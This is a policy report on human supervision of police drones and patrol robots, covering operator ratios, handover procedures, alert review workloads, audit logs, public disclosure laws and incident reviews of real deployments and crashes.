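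Scheff and colleagues show how quickly work can spread between operators. In a planning scenario from NASA's working group, five operators survey a region for wildfires with ten drones each. A small aircraft that isn't sharing its position flies through two of the survey areas. One operator reroutes three drones, the other reroutes four, and they have to agree on how to finish the survey. This is estimated to take ten minutes, a third of a 30-minute flight. Meanwhile, the first operator still has seven other drones to supervise, and the second has six.

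NASA treats the crew as an organisation with distinct roles. For instance, a small team could watch the weather and set restrictions that the software applies to every drone, so that operators don't each have to check the forecast. In the FAA-funded project, the crew consisted of a remote operator, a supervisor in the same room and, where necessary, a safety pilot at the launch site. The supervisor could take over drones or assign them to someone else.

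Scheff and colleagues also warn that keeping enough staff for rare, simultaneous failures would cancel the savings from automation and create more opportunities for human error. The point about cost is fair, but an agency that accepts it needs another plan for those failures, such as drones that can reach a safe landing place without help. A supervisor can provide only limited backup. In Ljungren's project, the supervisor's screen covers six operators, or up to 36 drones. If one operator falls ill and the supervisor takes over that operator's six drones, nobody is supervising the other five operators, so the plan should name a second backup.

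Handovers need fixed wording. In Ljungren's project, the person giving up control said "your controls" and the person taking it replied "my controls", as pilots and air traffic controllers do. Each operator and site also had a name that was hard to confuse with the others over the radio. In one flight test, an operator handed over four drones to go to the bathroom, which is sensible to practise because it will happen on most shifts.

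The words establish who has control, but the new pilot also needs to know what each drone is doing. An agency could require a short briefing for every drone, covering its location, its purpose, its battery and what the pilot expects to see next. At 15 seconds each, briefings for four drones would take a minute. Handing over the drones one at a time lets the first pilot keep watching the rest.

Scheff and colleagues treat fatigue and workload as one safety problem, which makes sense because a quiet shift can be as tiring as a busy one. They note that the people who suit the job often want a challenge and may leave if it becomes monotonous. Some organisations keep them engaged by asking them to help improve the screens and alerts. This won't keep operators awake late in a night shift, so an agency also needs scheduled breaks with a qualified replacement.

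Overloaded pilots may not ask for help. Ljungren's project therefore trained supervisors to recognise illness, excessive workload and errors in the people they supervise. A supervisor could look for signs such as late answers on the radio, repeated questions and commands to the wrong drone.

Pilots in the project had already flown a single drone beyond their sight. They took classroom tests, then passed checks in a simulator before making real flights. They had to show that they could recover or land the maximum number of drones, because a pilot who can supervise six on a calm day may be unable to bring six down in a storm. For later practice, Scheff and colleagues describe Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that disables parts of the company's systems at random so that engineers learn to cope. A drone instructor could similarly freeze the video from one drone in a simulator while the pilot is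 dealing with another.

### Part 108

Part 108 is the FAA's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. An executive order originally set a deadline of April 2. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on July 10, 2026, without making the contents public, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026). It was still under review on December 3, shortly before another deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

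The FAA's Part 108, proposed in August 2025, does not yet require anything of supervisors. It would require operators to train their staff, ensure that they are qualified and fit for duty, and keep detailed records, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Some staff would also need a federal security check. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) adds that organisations with certificates for larger and more complex operations would have to set up a training programme.

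These duties would presumably apply to supervisors as well as pilots, but the final rule may differ. Scheff and colleagues wanted it to include compulsory roles with standard requirements and to allow other roles suited to particular systems. Police and fire agencies that fly under Part 91 waivers will need to check how far the new rule covers them. Until the FAA publishes the rule, an agency can write its own requirements for supervisors, then revise them to fit.

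### Setting the ratio and lowering it

A waiver for four drones is an upper limit, and the right number on a given night may be two or one. It depends on what the drones are doing. An agency can begin by having several pilots fly one drone on each kind of job and timing how long they can safely leave it and how long each check takes, including the radio. The figures here are invented:

| Job | Interaction time | Neglect time | Share of the pilot's time |
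| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying to or from a call automatically | 10 seconds | 90 seconds | 10% |
| Watching a closed street | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 20% |
| Searching a park | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 50% |
| Following a suspect | Continuous | None | 100% |

The agency then uses its judgement to set a limit for the total, such as 60%. Under that limit, a pilot could watch two streets while two other drones are travelling, or search a park while one is travelling. Following a suspect takes all of a pilot's attention, so the agency has to make an exception that allows this job only when the pilot has no other drones. Even at the 60% limit, drones will sometimes need the pilot at the same time. If two drones each need the pilot 20% of the time and two others each need the pilot 10% of the time, at least two will need the pilot at once about 11% of the time.

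The rest of the procedure could be:

1. Test pilots in a simulator at the proposed ratio, with faults on two drones at once and then a problem that affects all of them. Set the time limit for each response beforehand.
2. Take the lowest of three numbers: the limit in the waiver, the calculated number and the number that every pilot on the roster handled within the time limits.
3. Start real flights with one drone fewer than that and a supervisor who has no drones of their own.
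4. Record every late response and every moment when two drones needed the pilot together, and compare them with the calculation. If drones overlap more often than predicted, lower the ratio.
5. Let any pilot lower the ratio without asking. Only the supervisor can raise it again.

The crew also needs to know beforehand what will lower the ratio during a shift:

| What happens | What the crew does |
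| --- | --- |
| A pilot has to follow a moving person | The pilot keeps that drone and hands over the others or sends them home |
| Bad weather, a network fault or a low aircraft affects several drones | The crew launches nothing new and lands the least important drones first |
| A pilot responds late or confuses two drones | The supervisor takes at least one drone, and the lower ratio stays for the rest of the shift |
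| The supervisor leaves or has to fly | Each pilot goes down to one drone as soon as the others can land safely |
| An update changes the screen or an automated function | Each pilot flies one drone until they have passed the simulator test again |

Suppose a pilot has four drones in the air. Two are watching closed streets around a festival, one is flying to a building where a break-in was reported, and one is returning to its dock. Together they take 60% of the pilot's time. Then a man runs out of the building and the sergeant asks the pilot to follow him, which raises the total to 150% of the pilot's time.

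The pilot follows the man and hands the two festival drones to the supervisor, one at a time. The supervisor also watches the fourth drone land. If the supervisor is already helping another pilot, the festival drones return home, and the sergeant has to send officers to watch the two streets.

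## Patrol robots that call a person only when something happens

A wheeled patrol robot could also watch those two streets. With alert-based oversight, nobody would have to look at its video until its software flagged something. When the software detects someone in a closed stairwell, for example, it sends a video clip and a location to a reviewer, an employee at a remote desk. The reviewer decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching, speak through the robot or send an officer.

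The reviewer may work for the police, the manufacturer or a private guard company, and often has other cameras to monitor. Johnson's *N.C. PD to utilize federal funds to automate surveillance footage analysis* reports that in 2024 the police crime centre in Raleigh, North Carolina, had direct access to 719 cameras. Analysts reviewed the footage by hand, often not until the next day or Monday morning. Denver7's *Boulder to use AI for non-emergency calls* reports that a new police centre in Boulder, Colorado, can monitor up to 225 feeds. These totals don't show how many feeds each person monitors. For a reviewer, the number of alerts and the time each one takes matter more than the number of cameras.

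Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an alert. Suppose a robot detects a man lying on the floor of a car park at 3 a.m. while the reviewer is in the bathroom. If the alert disappears after a minute, nobody may find him until morning. It would be safer to pass the alert to a second reviewer after 30 seconds and to the emergency dispatcher 30 seconds later. Meanwhile, the robot should stay back and keep its camera on the man, but not follow him if he gets up.

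### Times Square, Miami-Dade and Raleigh

In April 2023 New York officials planned to run the K5 in the Times Square subway station for seven months, at first with a human partner (Fortune, 2023), but the 400-pound robot patrolled for about two months that autumn. According to Governing, it could drive itself and scan its surroundings with four cameras, and passengers could press a button on it for help. Sommerfeldt reported in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that two police officers had to accompany it at all times to stop people vandalising it. Mayor Eric Adams said the escort would end after the pilot.

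Even then, the K5 may not have patrolled much. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* reports that a security officer rarely saw it away from its charger and that its effect on crime was unclear. During one protest, a dozen police officers guarded the robot while it stood switched off behind barricades, according to the West Side Spirit opinion column *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start*. The city does not appear to have published counts of the robot's alerts or the incidents it detected.

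The police put the K5 in storage in December 2023 and retired it after the pilot formally ended in February 2024. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) criticised the police for leaving health and safety information about the K5 out of their published policy. In September 2024 the mayor's office still had no new use for the robot, according to PoliticsNY's *Why, robot?* (2024).

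The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida launched a self-driving patrol car, the PUG, on October 1, 2025. It is a modified Ford Explorer with licence plate readers and a drone on the roof. The car drives itself, but a deputy stays in it as a safety driver (Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together*, 2025). The office says that software adjusts the patrol route in real time, but *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) describes preset routes. Deputies need to know which is correct so they can tell whether a person chose the streets the car patrols.

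According to the launch announcement on Business Wire, a press-release service, a 12-month pilot would evaluate response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust. For that period, though, the office assigned the car to community affairs and planned to take it to public events. Asking residents at these events could show whether they trust the car, but not whether it deters burglars.

The Policing Lab, the nonprofit that developed the PUG, planned six months of community engagement, followed by six months to a year of tests in a closed area with a safety driver, according to Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026). On that schedule, the 12-month pilot would end before the car had done any ordinary patrols without a driver. In January 2026, WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026) still described the car as preparing for service. The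 sheriff's office does not appear to have published any results.

Wardwell and Wilkinson (2026), in *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?*, reported in October that Raleigh police were considering autonomous vehicles that would follow preset downtown routes and stream live video to the crime centre. This is still a proposal, so there are no results to measure. The department would first have to decide who would watch the video, since about 10% of its posts were vacant in 2024. It was also planning to automate some of its video analysis, which could mean more alerts for the same analysts.

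Dublin, Ohio, does have results from a similar trial. A robot from Knightscope, the K5's manufacturer, patrolled a parking garage there from July 2025 to May 2026. It identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). The city decided to end the agreement and expected to pay $67,548 after a refund. A count of zero is hard to interpret, because the robot may have deterred crime, missed it or patrolled a garage where there was none. Sending an employee over a barrier at night would at least have tested whether the robot could detect an intruder.

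### Why most alerts are false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when real incidents are rare. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 observations in an eight-hour night, about one every three seconds, and five of them contain a real incident. The software detects 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes. On average, this gives:

Real alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100

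Share of alerts that are real = 4.5 ÷ 104.5 = 4.3%

The reviewer gets about 104 alerts, and only one in 23 is real. Most are false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, because there are 1,999 ordinary scenes for every real incident. The calculation treats each observation as independent, but a real robot may flag the same flapping tarpaulin on every lap, so the false alerts will often look alike.

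This wears down attention because a reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right about 96% of the time. After 40 false alerts caused by tarpaulins, anyone might start to judge the clips from their thumbnails. About four of the five incidents get a response if a fresh reviewer recognises 90% of the real alerts, compared with 2.7 if a tired reviewer recognises 60%.

The agency could raise the threshold, which means making the software surer of an event before it sends an alert. This reduces false alerts but also misses more incidents. The detection and false-alarm rates here are invented to show the trade-off:

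| Threshold | Real incidents detected | Ordinary scenes flagged | Alerts per night | Share that are real | Incidents missed by the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 98% | 3% | 305 | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 104 | 4.3% | 0.5 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 13 | 23% | 2.0 |

With the high threshold, a fresh reviewer who recognises 90% of the real alerts will respond to 2.7 incidents, the same number as the tired reviewer with the medium threshold. The high threshold also leaves the supervisor with no clips of the missed incidents to check the next morning.

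Limiting alerts to places where nobody should be may work better. Suppose four of the five incidents happen in locked areas, which account for 2,000 of the observations. With the medium threshold and alerts only from those areas, the reviewer gets about 24 alerts a night, of which 15% are real. Detecting the fifth incident, in a public area, then depends on a passer-by or another camera.

### Training and staffing the reviewers

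Reviewers need much of the same training as operators in how automation fails, because they are also subject to automation bias. They also need to know the site, because someone who has walked the route at night will recognise the shadow that the software keeps reporting as a person. During training, reviewers should start each clip a few seconds before the alert and describe what they see before reading the software's label. They should also practise choosing a response, because a report of a "possible weapon" will bring different officers to the scene than a report of a "man carrying an umbrella".

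An agency can keep reviewers alert by mixing recordings of staged incidents into ordinary shifts. Adding ten to the 104 alerts in the example would raise the share that need a response from one in 23 to about one in eight. The supervisor could also see what share of the staged incidents each reviewer catches. The system should reveal that an incident was staged as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anybody sends a patrol car.

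The number of robots per reviewer should depend on how long alerts have to wait. At 13 alerts an hour and two minutes each, one robot takes up about 26 minutes of every hour, or 43.5% of the reviewer's time. If alerts arrive at random and each takes exactly two minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait:

Average wait = *b* × *t* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on alerts and *t* is the time per alert. With one robot, the average wait is about 46 seconds. A second robot raises *b* to 87% and the wait to nearly seven minutes. A third would bring 78 minutes of work every hour, so the queue would keep growing.

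In this example, each reviewer should therefore cover one robot, but could cover more if the robots raised fewer false alerts. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people if each works 1,800 hours, plus cover for breaks.

### Whether patrol robots save staff

Sean Malinowski of the Policing Lab told Government Fleet that the PUG could provide about 8,000 hours of patrol a year. He estimated that this might cost a third as much as putting an officer in a car, though his team was still working out the price. Cardona, a police captain, argues in *When the patrol car drives itself* that such vehicles let officers concentrate on investigations and other work that needs people. Departments with many vacancies do need that help. But as long as the PUG needs a safety driver, 8,000 hours of patrol will take four deputies working 2,000 hours each.

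Adams said the K5 cost $9 an hour, but that figure left out its escort. According to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, private guards earn about $40,000 a year on average, around half as much as police officers. At $80,000 a year each, the two officers escorting the K5 would cost about $77 an hour before benefits, bringing the total to about $86 an hour. New York salaries may well be higher than average.

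A robot without an escort could still be cheaper than a guard. San Antonio's airport considered leasing a Knightscope robot for $21,000 a year. If it ran for 8,000 hours a year, the lease would cost about $2.60 an hour. Adding 26 minutes of alert review per hour, at a guard's pay, would bring the total to roughly $11 an hour, compared with $19 for the guard.

That leaves out the work of charging, cleaning and rescuing the robot, and of sending officers to false alerts. In 2017 a Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., and someone had to retrieve it. If an employee has to stay on site in case this happens, most or all of the saving disappears.

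The robot also has to do the guard's job. The San Antonio airport turned down the lease after a one-month test in which the robot struggled to navigate and didn't respond efficiently to door alarms. Proof News, which produced the article with 404 Media, identified 21 security-robot programmes since 2015 and found that at least 13 had ended. Pilots can end for reasons unrelated to performance. Salem, Oregon, for example, said it had no more funding for its robots. But Knightscope has bought a company that supplies human guards, so it apparently expects customers to keep wanting them.

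An agency can check the claim during a trial by recording every hour that staff spend escorting the robot, reviewing its alerts, recovering it and responding to its false alarms. It should then subtract those hours from only the hours that officers would otherwise have spent on patrol. If nobody used to patrol the garage at night, the robot may make it safer, but it doesn't free any officers.

### When somebody should watch continuously

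Alert-based oversight is reasonable if the robot can safely wait for an answer and a missed event is unlikely to leave anyone in danger. An agency should require a person to watch continuously, with no other robots or cameras to look after, if any of these conditions applies:

| Condition | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The robot could hurt someone before a reviewer answers an alert | A 400-pound robot moving among subway passengers |
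| It can't safely stop and wait | A patrol car in a traffic lane |
| It is speaking to, following or identifying someone | A robot telling a teenager to leave a park |
| A missed event could cost a life and nobody else is likely to notice it | A worker alone in a chemical store at night |
| Nobody has tested the software at this site or since its last update | The first weeks on a new route |
| Alerts often wait too long or the link often drops | A reviewer with two robots and a seven-minute queue |

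A person watching from a distance can still react too slowly. In 2016 a Knightscope robot ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a shopping centre in California. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid the child and that he ran backwards into it. A remote employee would have had almost no time to react, so a robot near children has to move slowly and stop by itself. During a trial, it should also have an attendant close enough to press its stop button.

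A car leaves a reviewer even less time. At 30 mph it travels about 40 metres in three seconds, and more than 600 metres in the 46 seconds an average alert waits in the example. A remote reviewer can decide whether to send an officer to a break-in, but can't be responsible for the steering. Miami-Dade is right to keep a deputy in the car, and Raleigh should do the same until tests on its own streets show the car can drive safely without one.

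A fenced police car pound at night may meet none of these conditions, so a slow robot could patrol it and call someone only when its software detects an intruder. When the gates open on Saturday morning for families to collect their cars, the robot should be back on its charger, or somebody should watch it until the gates close.

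## Reviewing deployments and correcting weak oversight

Without a good audit log, a reviewer can't check an operator's account of an incident and can only decide whom to believe. Suppose a patrol robot is still driving its route when the police car pound opens on Saturday, and it bumps into a pushchair and stops. The child is unharmed, and the officer monitoring the robot says she ordered it back to its charger an hour earlier. She may be right, but any operator in her position has a reason to blame the machine. During the debate over armed robots in San Francisco, The Marshall Project (2022) asked what happens if an operator claims that the robot malfunctioned or that the training was inadequate.

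### What the log has to record

The Policing Project wants operators' commands to go into audit logs automatically, but it doesn't specify the fields. An agency could start with this minimum set:

| Question | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Who authorised the deployment? | Name, time, purpose and end point, plus any refusal or later change |
| Who was in control? | Personal login, date of last qualification, every handover, and the number of other robots the person was supervising |
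| Which mode was active? | The mode and the state of every safety function, with the time and cause of each change |
| What did the operator see? | The video, alerts, mode and battery level as they appeared on the operator's screen |
| What did the operator command? | Each command, with the time the operator sent it and the time the robot received it |
| What did the robot do? | Position, speed, contacts, falls, faults and breaks in the link |
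| How had the agency set it up? | Software version, speed limit, lost-link setting, and who last changed them |

The New York police log of each robot deployment would answer the first question and part of the second, but little else.

The robot and the tablet need synchronised clocks. If the tablet's clock is two seconds fast, an order can appear in the log after the movement it caused, and the robot will seem to have acted by itself. The robot also has to keep recording while the link is down. Numbering the log entries makes a deletion obvious, and a second copy of the log should be stored where neither the operator nor the administrator can edit it.

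Video is the most contentious field, because a drone on its way to an emergency films everyone it passes. The ACLU opposes recording on the way. Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for it, since collisions can happen then too. They suggest recording the whole deployment and deleting the video after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. This is a reasonable compromise if the period is long enough for people to complain. The agency should also log who opens the recordings so that auditors can check for misuse. The San Diego Fire-Rescue Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Bomb Squad Robots* (2023) provides for this.

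### Finding an unexplained mode change

The log from the car pound might look like this:

| Time | Source | Event | Robot's mode | Recorded cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 07:58:10 | Tablet | Officer 14 orders the robot back to its charger | Patrol | Officer 14 |
| 07:58:11 | Robot | Leaves its route | Return | Order from officer 14 |
| 08:03:40 | Robot | Loses the link behind a row of vans | Return | Weak signal |
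| 08:03:52 | Robot | Regains the link | Return | Signal restored |
| 08:03:53 | Robot | Starts its route again | Patrol | None |
| 08:04:05 | Tablet | Officer 14 logs out with "Return" on the screen | Patrol | Officer 14 |
| 09:06:20 | Robot | Touches an object and stops | Stopped | Bumper contact |

The reviewer looks for the cause of each mode change. An order accounts for the change at 07:58:11, and the bumper for the last one. The change at 08:03:53 has no obvious cause, but it came one second after the link returned, so the software may have resumed the saved route when it reconnected. The settings record shows that the administrator installed an update two days earlier. To test this, the reviewer can close the pound and break the link repeatedly with the old software and then the new. If the robot resumes its patrol only with the new software, the update is almost certainly responsible.

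The officer gave the order and logged out before the robot reached its charger, but her screen still showed "Return" 12 seconds after the mode had changed. If the department had never told her to wait until the robot docked, most of the fault lies with the software and the procedure. Disciplining her would not prevent the same thing from happening again.

### Separating the causes of an accident

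In 2011 a San Francisco police robot dropped one of the grenades that a family had found among a dead relative's belongings. Gizmodo's *Robot Cops Aren't Supposed to Drop Grenades and Run Over Them* describes a news video in which the operator then drove the robot over it. Governing later noted that none of the grenades exploded. A police spokesman said only that technicians were disposing of the grenades safely, according to The Register (2011), and the department does not appear to have published the cause of the incident.

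The operator may have been careless, or the camera may not have shown the ground in front of the tracks. The squad may never have practised picking up small, round objects. A supervisor may also have approved a plan that left no safe place to put a dropped grenade. Each explanation calls for a different correction:

| Cause | Question that helps to identify it | Likely correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
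| Operator error | Did the operator have the information, time and training to act differently? | Retrain and retest the operator |
| Design | Does it happen again with another competent operator or another robot? | Change the function or switch it off |
| Training | Had the operator practised this situation, and do colleagues make the same mistake? | Change the course for everyone |
| Supervision | Did somebody approve an unsuitable task, rush it or give the operator too many robots? | Change the approval rules or the staffing |

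More than one row can apply to an incident. In November 2020 a police drone over Poole, in southern England, drifted out of sight and hit the wall of a house. The wind at 400 feet was stronger than forecast and above the manufacturer's limit, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). One of the drone's two batteries had also disconnected shortly after take-off, which restricted its top speed, and the user manual didn't mention the restriction, according to CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract*. Without those details, the accident could pass for a pilot's misjudgement. DroneXL (2022) reported that the AAIB addressed its recommendations to the manufacturer and the aviation regulator rather than to the police. Dorset Police still updated its pilots' training and bought drones that cope better with wind.

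Recorded data can also suggest that the pilot made a mistake. DroneDJ describes a police drone that drifted away when its automatic return function wasn't working. It could still respond to manual control, but the data showed no manual input after the pilot tried the return function. The force proposed lengthy retraining for that pilot. But if the pilot had never practised without the return function, colleagues who took the same course probably need that practice too.

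A design fault is hard to recognise from a single crash, so a force that looks only at its own crash might retrain a pilot who did nothing wrong. In January 2019 a police drone in Manchester spiralled into a stream, and its data showed an error in one of its four motors, according to the AAIB (2019). Five weeks later a motor failed on a Leicester police drone during a training flight in the rain. The AAIB found that the pilot had judged the weather suitable because of the drone's water-resistance rating. Thompson (2020), in *Crash warning issued over police drones*, reported that the AAIB had by then collected details of 16 crashes involving the same series in 18 months, seven of them flown by police or emergency services. Moisture could make the drones fail without warning.

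Recorded data is sometimes not enough to explain an accident. In 2022 a police drone hovering over a building in Bangor, Wales, lost power and fell onto the roof. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the battery had probably disconnected, either because nobody had latched it fully or because the latch had worn out. A photograph of the latch before take-off could have helped the investigators tell whether the cause was a poor pre-flight check or poor maintenance.

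In August 2025 a drone taking off in Sheerness, Kent, struck a telegraph cable and then a bystander, who needed hospital treatment for a hand injury. The AAIB (2026) covered the accident in a short entry, a type of report based wholly or largely on the pilot's own account. According to DroneXL (2026), the drone belonged to Kent Police, the bystander was a child, and the officer had not seen the cable during a "rapid deployment". The police watchdog served a misconduct notice on a special inspector.

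DroneXL argues that the first known injury to a civilian by a UK police drone deserved a full investigation. The AAIB replied that an investigation was unlikely to produce new findings for aviation safety in general. That may be true, since pilots already know that cables are dangerous. But Kent Police still needs to know whether the pilot skipped a check, had never learned to do it properly or was under pressure to hurry. A misconduct case against one officer may not establish which.

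DroneXL also reports that the UK's police chiefs' council admitted that drone safety records were scattered across "personal drives". As a result, another fault like the one in the rain could take longer to find.

### What the public gets to see

The Policing Project proposes that police disclose, for each deployment, how the robot served an authorised purpose, what kind of incident it was, which data and analytics were involved, and how the incident ended. These disclosures would help people judge whether the deployment was justified, but not whether anybody had the robot under control, because the list omits faults, lost links and takeovers. The project calls its list a minimum, so an agency could add them.

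Under the same proposals, police should also announce in advance where a patrol robot will go and why. Otherwise they might send robots to some neighbourhoods and officers to others, or discourage people from attending a protest or a place of worship. An agency could keep a location secret if it documented significant reasons. Publishing the area and dates should normally be enough, because a detailed timetable would mainly help burglars.

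The Policing Project wants officials such as state attorneys general or inspectors general to audit police robots routinely. To enforce the rules, it suggests letting injured people sue or creating an independent body that can compensate them. Isaacs and colleagues doubt that lawsuits alone would work, because American officials are generally immune unless they have violated a "clearly established" right, and courts have decided few cases about robots. Isaacs and colleagues suggest a compensation fund that the companies selling the robots and the agencies buying them would pay for. Victims might get money sooner from a fund, but it should pay out only after the agency hands over its log, because otherwise no one may ever learn what caused the injury.

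California already requires regular disclosure under AB 481. Police must publish a report within a year of getting their equipment policy approved, then every year for as long as the equipment is available for use, according to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*. For each type of equipment, the report must cover:

- how police used it and for what purpose
- complaints and concerns
- the results of any internal audits, any violations of the policy, and what police did about them
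- the yearly cost and the source of the money
- the quantity the agency owns
- the quantity it plans to buy in the next year

Police must hold a public meeting within 30 days of publishing the report. The local governing body then votes on whether to renew the policy, and it must refuse or demand changes if police have broken the rules. This gives the body real power, but how well it can use that power depends on what police choose to count. AB 481 does not define "use", as the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025) points out. Los Angeles police leave out "deployment", by which they mean displaying equipment in public, while Long Beach police report deployments and uses separately. A robot dog that stands beside a protest might therefore appear in Long Beach's report but not in Los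 Angeles's. Both organisations campaign against police militarisation, but anyone can check this difference in the published reports.

The law also requires departments to report the results of "any" internal audits, so a department that carried out none has no results to report. Pasadena Now describes a police report in which internal audits found no violations or misuse. Such a result means little unless readers know how many deployments the auditors examined and how they chose them.

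Some departments don't publish their reports on time. In August 2025, Santa Ana police admitted to a meeting of about ten people that they had been out of compliance for two years and had "dropped the ball", LAist reported. Their new report listed 30 uses in field incidents and 11 at community events over a year, according to KFI AM 640's *Santa Ana Police Admit Noncompliance with Military Equipment Law* (2025), and residents complained that it lacked detail.

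### An outside audit in New York

New York's independent inspector general for the police audited the department's drones, and the audit accompanied the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024). Police deployed drones 136 times in 2022 and 2,871 times in the first nine months of 2024. Of the 2024 deployments, 1,715 came from the drone-as-first-responder programme. Another 817 fell under "public safety, emergency, or other situation" with a senior officer's approval, compared with only five in 2022.

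These two categories make up 88% of the 2024 deployments, and neither shows much about what the drones were doing. The figures come from the NYPD's quarterly *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations Report*, which counts uses by reason and borough. These counts cannot show how many drones crashed or lost their link, or how often a pilot had to take over.

The audit's table also contains mistakes. Its categories for 2023 add up to 564 deployments, but it gives the total as 540, apparently because somebody left out the 24 deployments in a new training category. The overall total of 3,810 should be 3,843. The errors are small, but they show why an agency should publish the individual records as well as the totals.

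When the auditors compared the written policy with practice, they found that several units were running their own drones, although the policy required one specialist unit to operate and supervise every flight. The policy also did not mention that some models could take off, patrol and land without a pilot's intervention. The auditors found no sign that police were using those features at the time, although the department planned autonomous flights to emergency calls.

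They could not establish whether the flights had followed the policy. They had asked for records in May 2024, and police sent some on December 13, five days before publication. The only deployment records came from the Transit Bureau.

In all ten recommendations, the inspector general asked police to update the policy document, but none set a deadline for handing over the missing records. Police accepted all ten in March 2025, according to the NYPD (2025), but they could carry out every one without answering the main question. They revised the policy in February 2026, but the revision note in the NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) gives a new city law as the reason. The inspector general follows up on old recommendations, and the New York City Department of Investigation (2026) covered the status of 275 of them, but this follow-up can't enforce a deadline that no recommendation set.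 An audit law should give auditors direct access to the log so that they don't have to wait for the department to send it.

### Measuring oversight

An agency also needs to know whether its operators are paying attention before something goes wrong. It could track five measures, including responses to injected faults like those in the operators' tests:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
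| --- | --- | --- |
| Response time to injected faults | Whether operators notice problems in time | Operators may guess that a test is coming, and an average hides the slowest response |
| Missed alerts | Overload or inattention | It leaves out events for which the software raised no alert |
| Overrides | How often people correct the robot | It depends on how many mistakes the robot makes |
| Unauthorised uses | Whether staff follow the policy | It may rise because logging has improved |
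| Lapsed qualifications | Whether the administrator's controls work | A current qualification doesn't prove that anyone is watching |

Override rates are the easiest measure to misread because they don't show how many mistakes the operator missed. Suppose a robot makes 500 decisions in a month and its operator correctly overrides five of them, or 1%. The operator caught every mistake if the robot made only five, but missed 40 if it made 45.

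To tell them apart, a reviewer can examine a random sample of the 495 decisions that the operator accepted. If eight out of 100 were wrong, the operator probably missed about 40 mistakes in total and caught only one in nine. If none of the 100 were wrong, the 495 could still include as many as 13 mistakes, at 95% confidence. A clean sample is reassuring, but the agency still needs injected faults, because those are the only mistakes whose exact number it knows.

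A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. In December 2025 a drone was searching for a missing person at night in Willington, County Durham, when its battery ran low and it began to fly home automatically. Someone cancelled the return, and the drone collided with something while under manual control, according to the AAIB (2026). The entry doesn't include a reason for the decision, which may have been sensible. Reviewers should therefore record whether each override helped. They should not set a target for the number of overrides, because operators can meet it by interfering with a robot that is working properly.

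### Suspending a robot and returning it to service

Agencies should agree on corrective action before an incident, when nobody's reputation depends on the answer. The rule could be:

| What the review finds | Immediate action | Condition for returning to normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator misses faults that colleagues catch | Take the operator off that task and retrain them | The operator passes a new test with different faults |
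| Several operators miss the same fault | Reduce autonomy, for example by requiring an order at every corner | The agency changes the screen or the course, and every operator passes |
| Responses are late only when one person has several robots | Reduce the number of robots per operator | Operators meet the time limit before the agency adds a robot |
| An operator's qualification has lapsed | Block the next login | The operator requalifies |
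| Someone uses a robot without authority or alters a log | Suspend that person's access and preserve the records | An outside reviewer reports, and the agency closes the gap |
| A robot injures someone, or moves in a way that nobody can explain | Suspend the function on every robot with the same software | The agency finds the cause, corrects it and repeats the test |

A suspension should cover only the faulty function if the robot's other functions are still safe to use. A bomb squad that grounds all its robots may have to send a technician to a suspicious package on foot. If only the automatic stair climbing is faulty, the squad can still drive the robot manually on level ground. When nobody can tell which function failed, the whole robot should stay out of service.

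Someone who neither ordered the deployment nor operated the robot should decide when it returns to service and record the reason. Otherwise, a commander who wants the robot back soon could also be the one judging whether it is ready. If the review doesn't find a cause, the suspended function should stay off.

The number of tests needed depends on how often the fault occurred before the correction. If the patrol robot resumed its route every time the link returned, a few clean tests will be fairly convincing. If it did so only once in 20 reconnections, the team needs 59 clean tests in a row, for the same reason as in the operators' tests. At a minute each, these take about an hour in a closed yard.

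The department can then let the robot patrol the car pound again at night, with the gates locked. The monitoring officer stays logged in until the robot has docked. For the first four Saturdays, a colleague walks over to the charger at half past eight and keeps the gates shut until the robot is on it.
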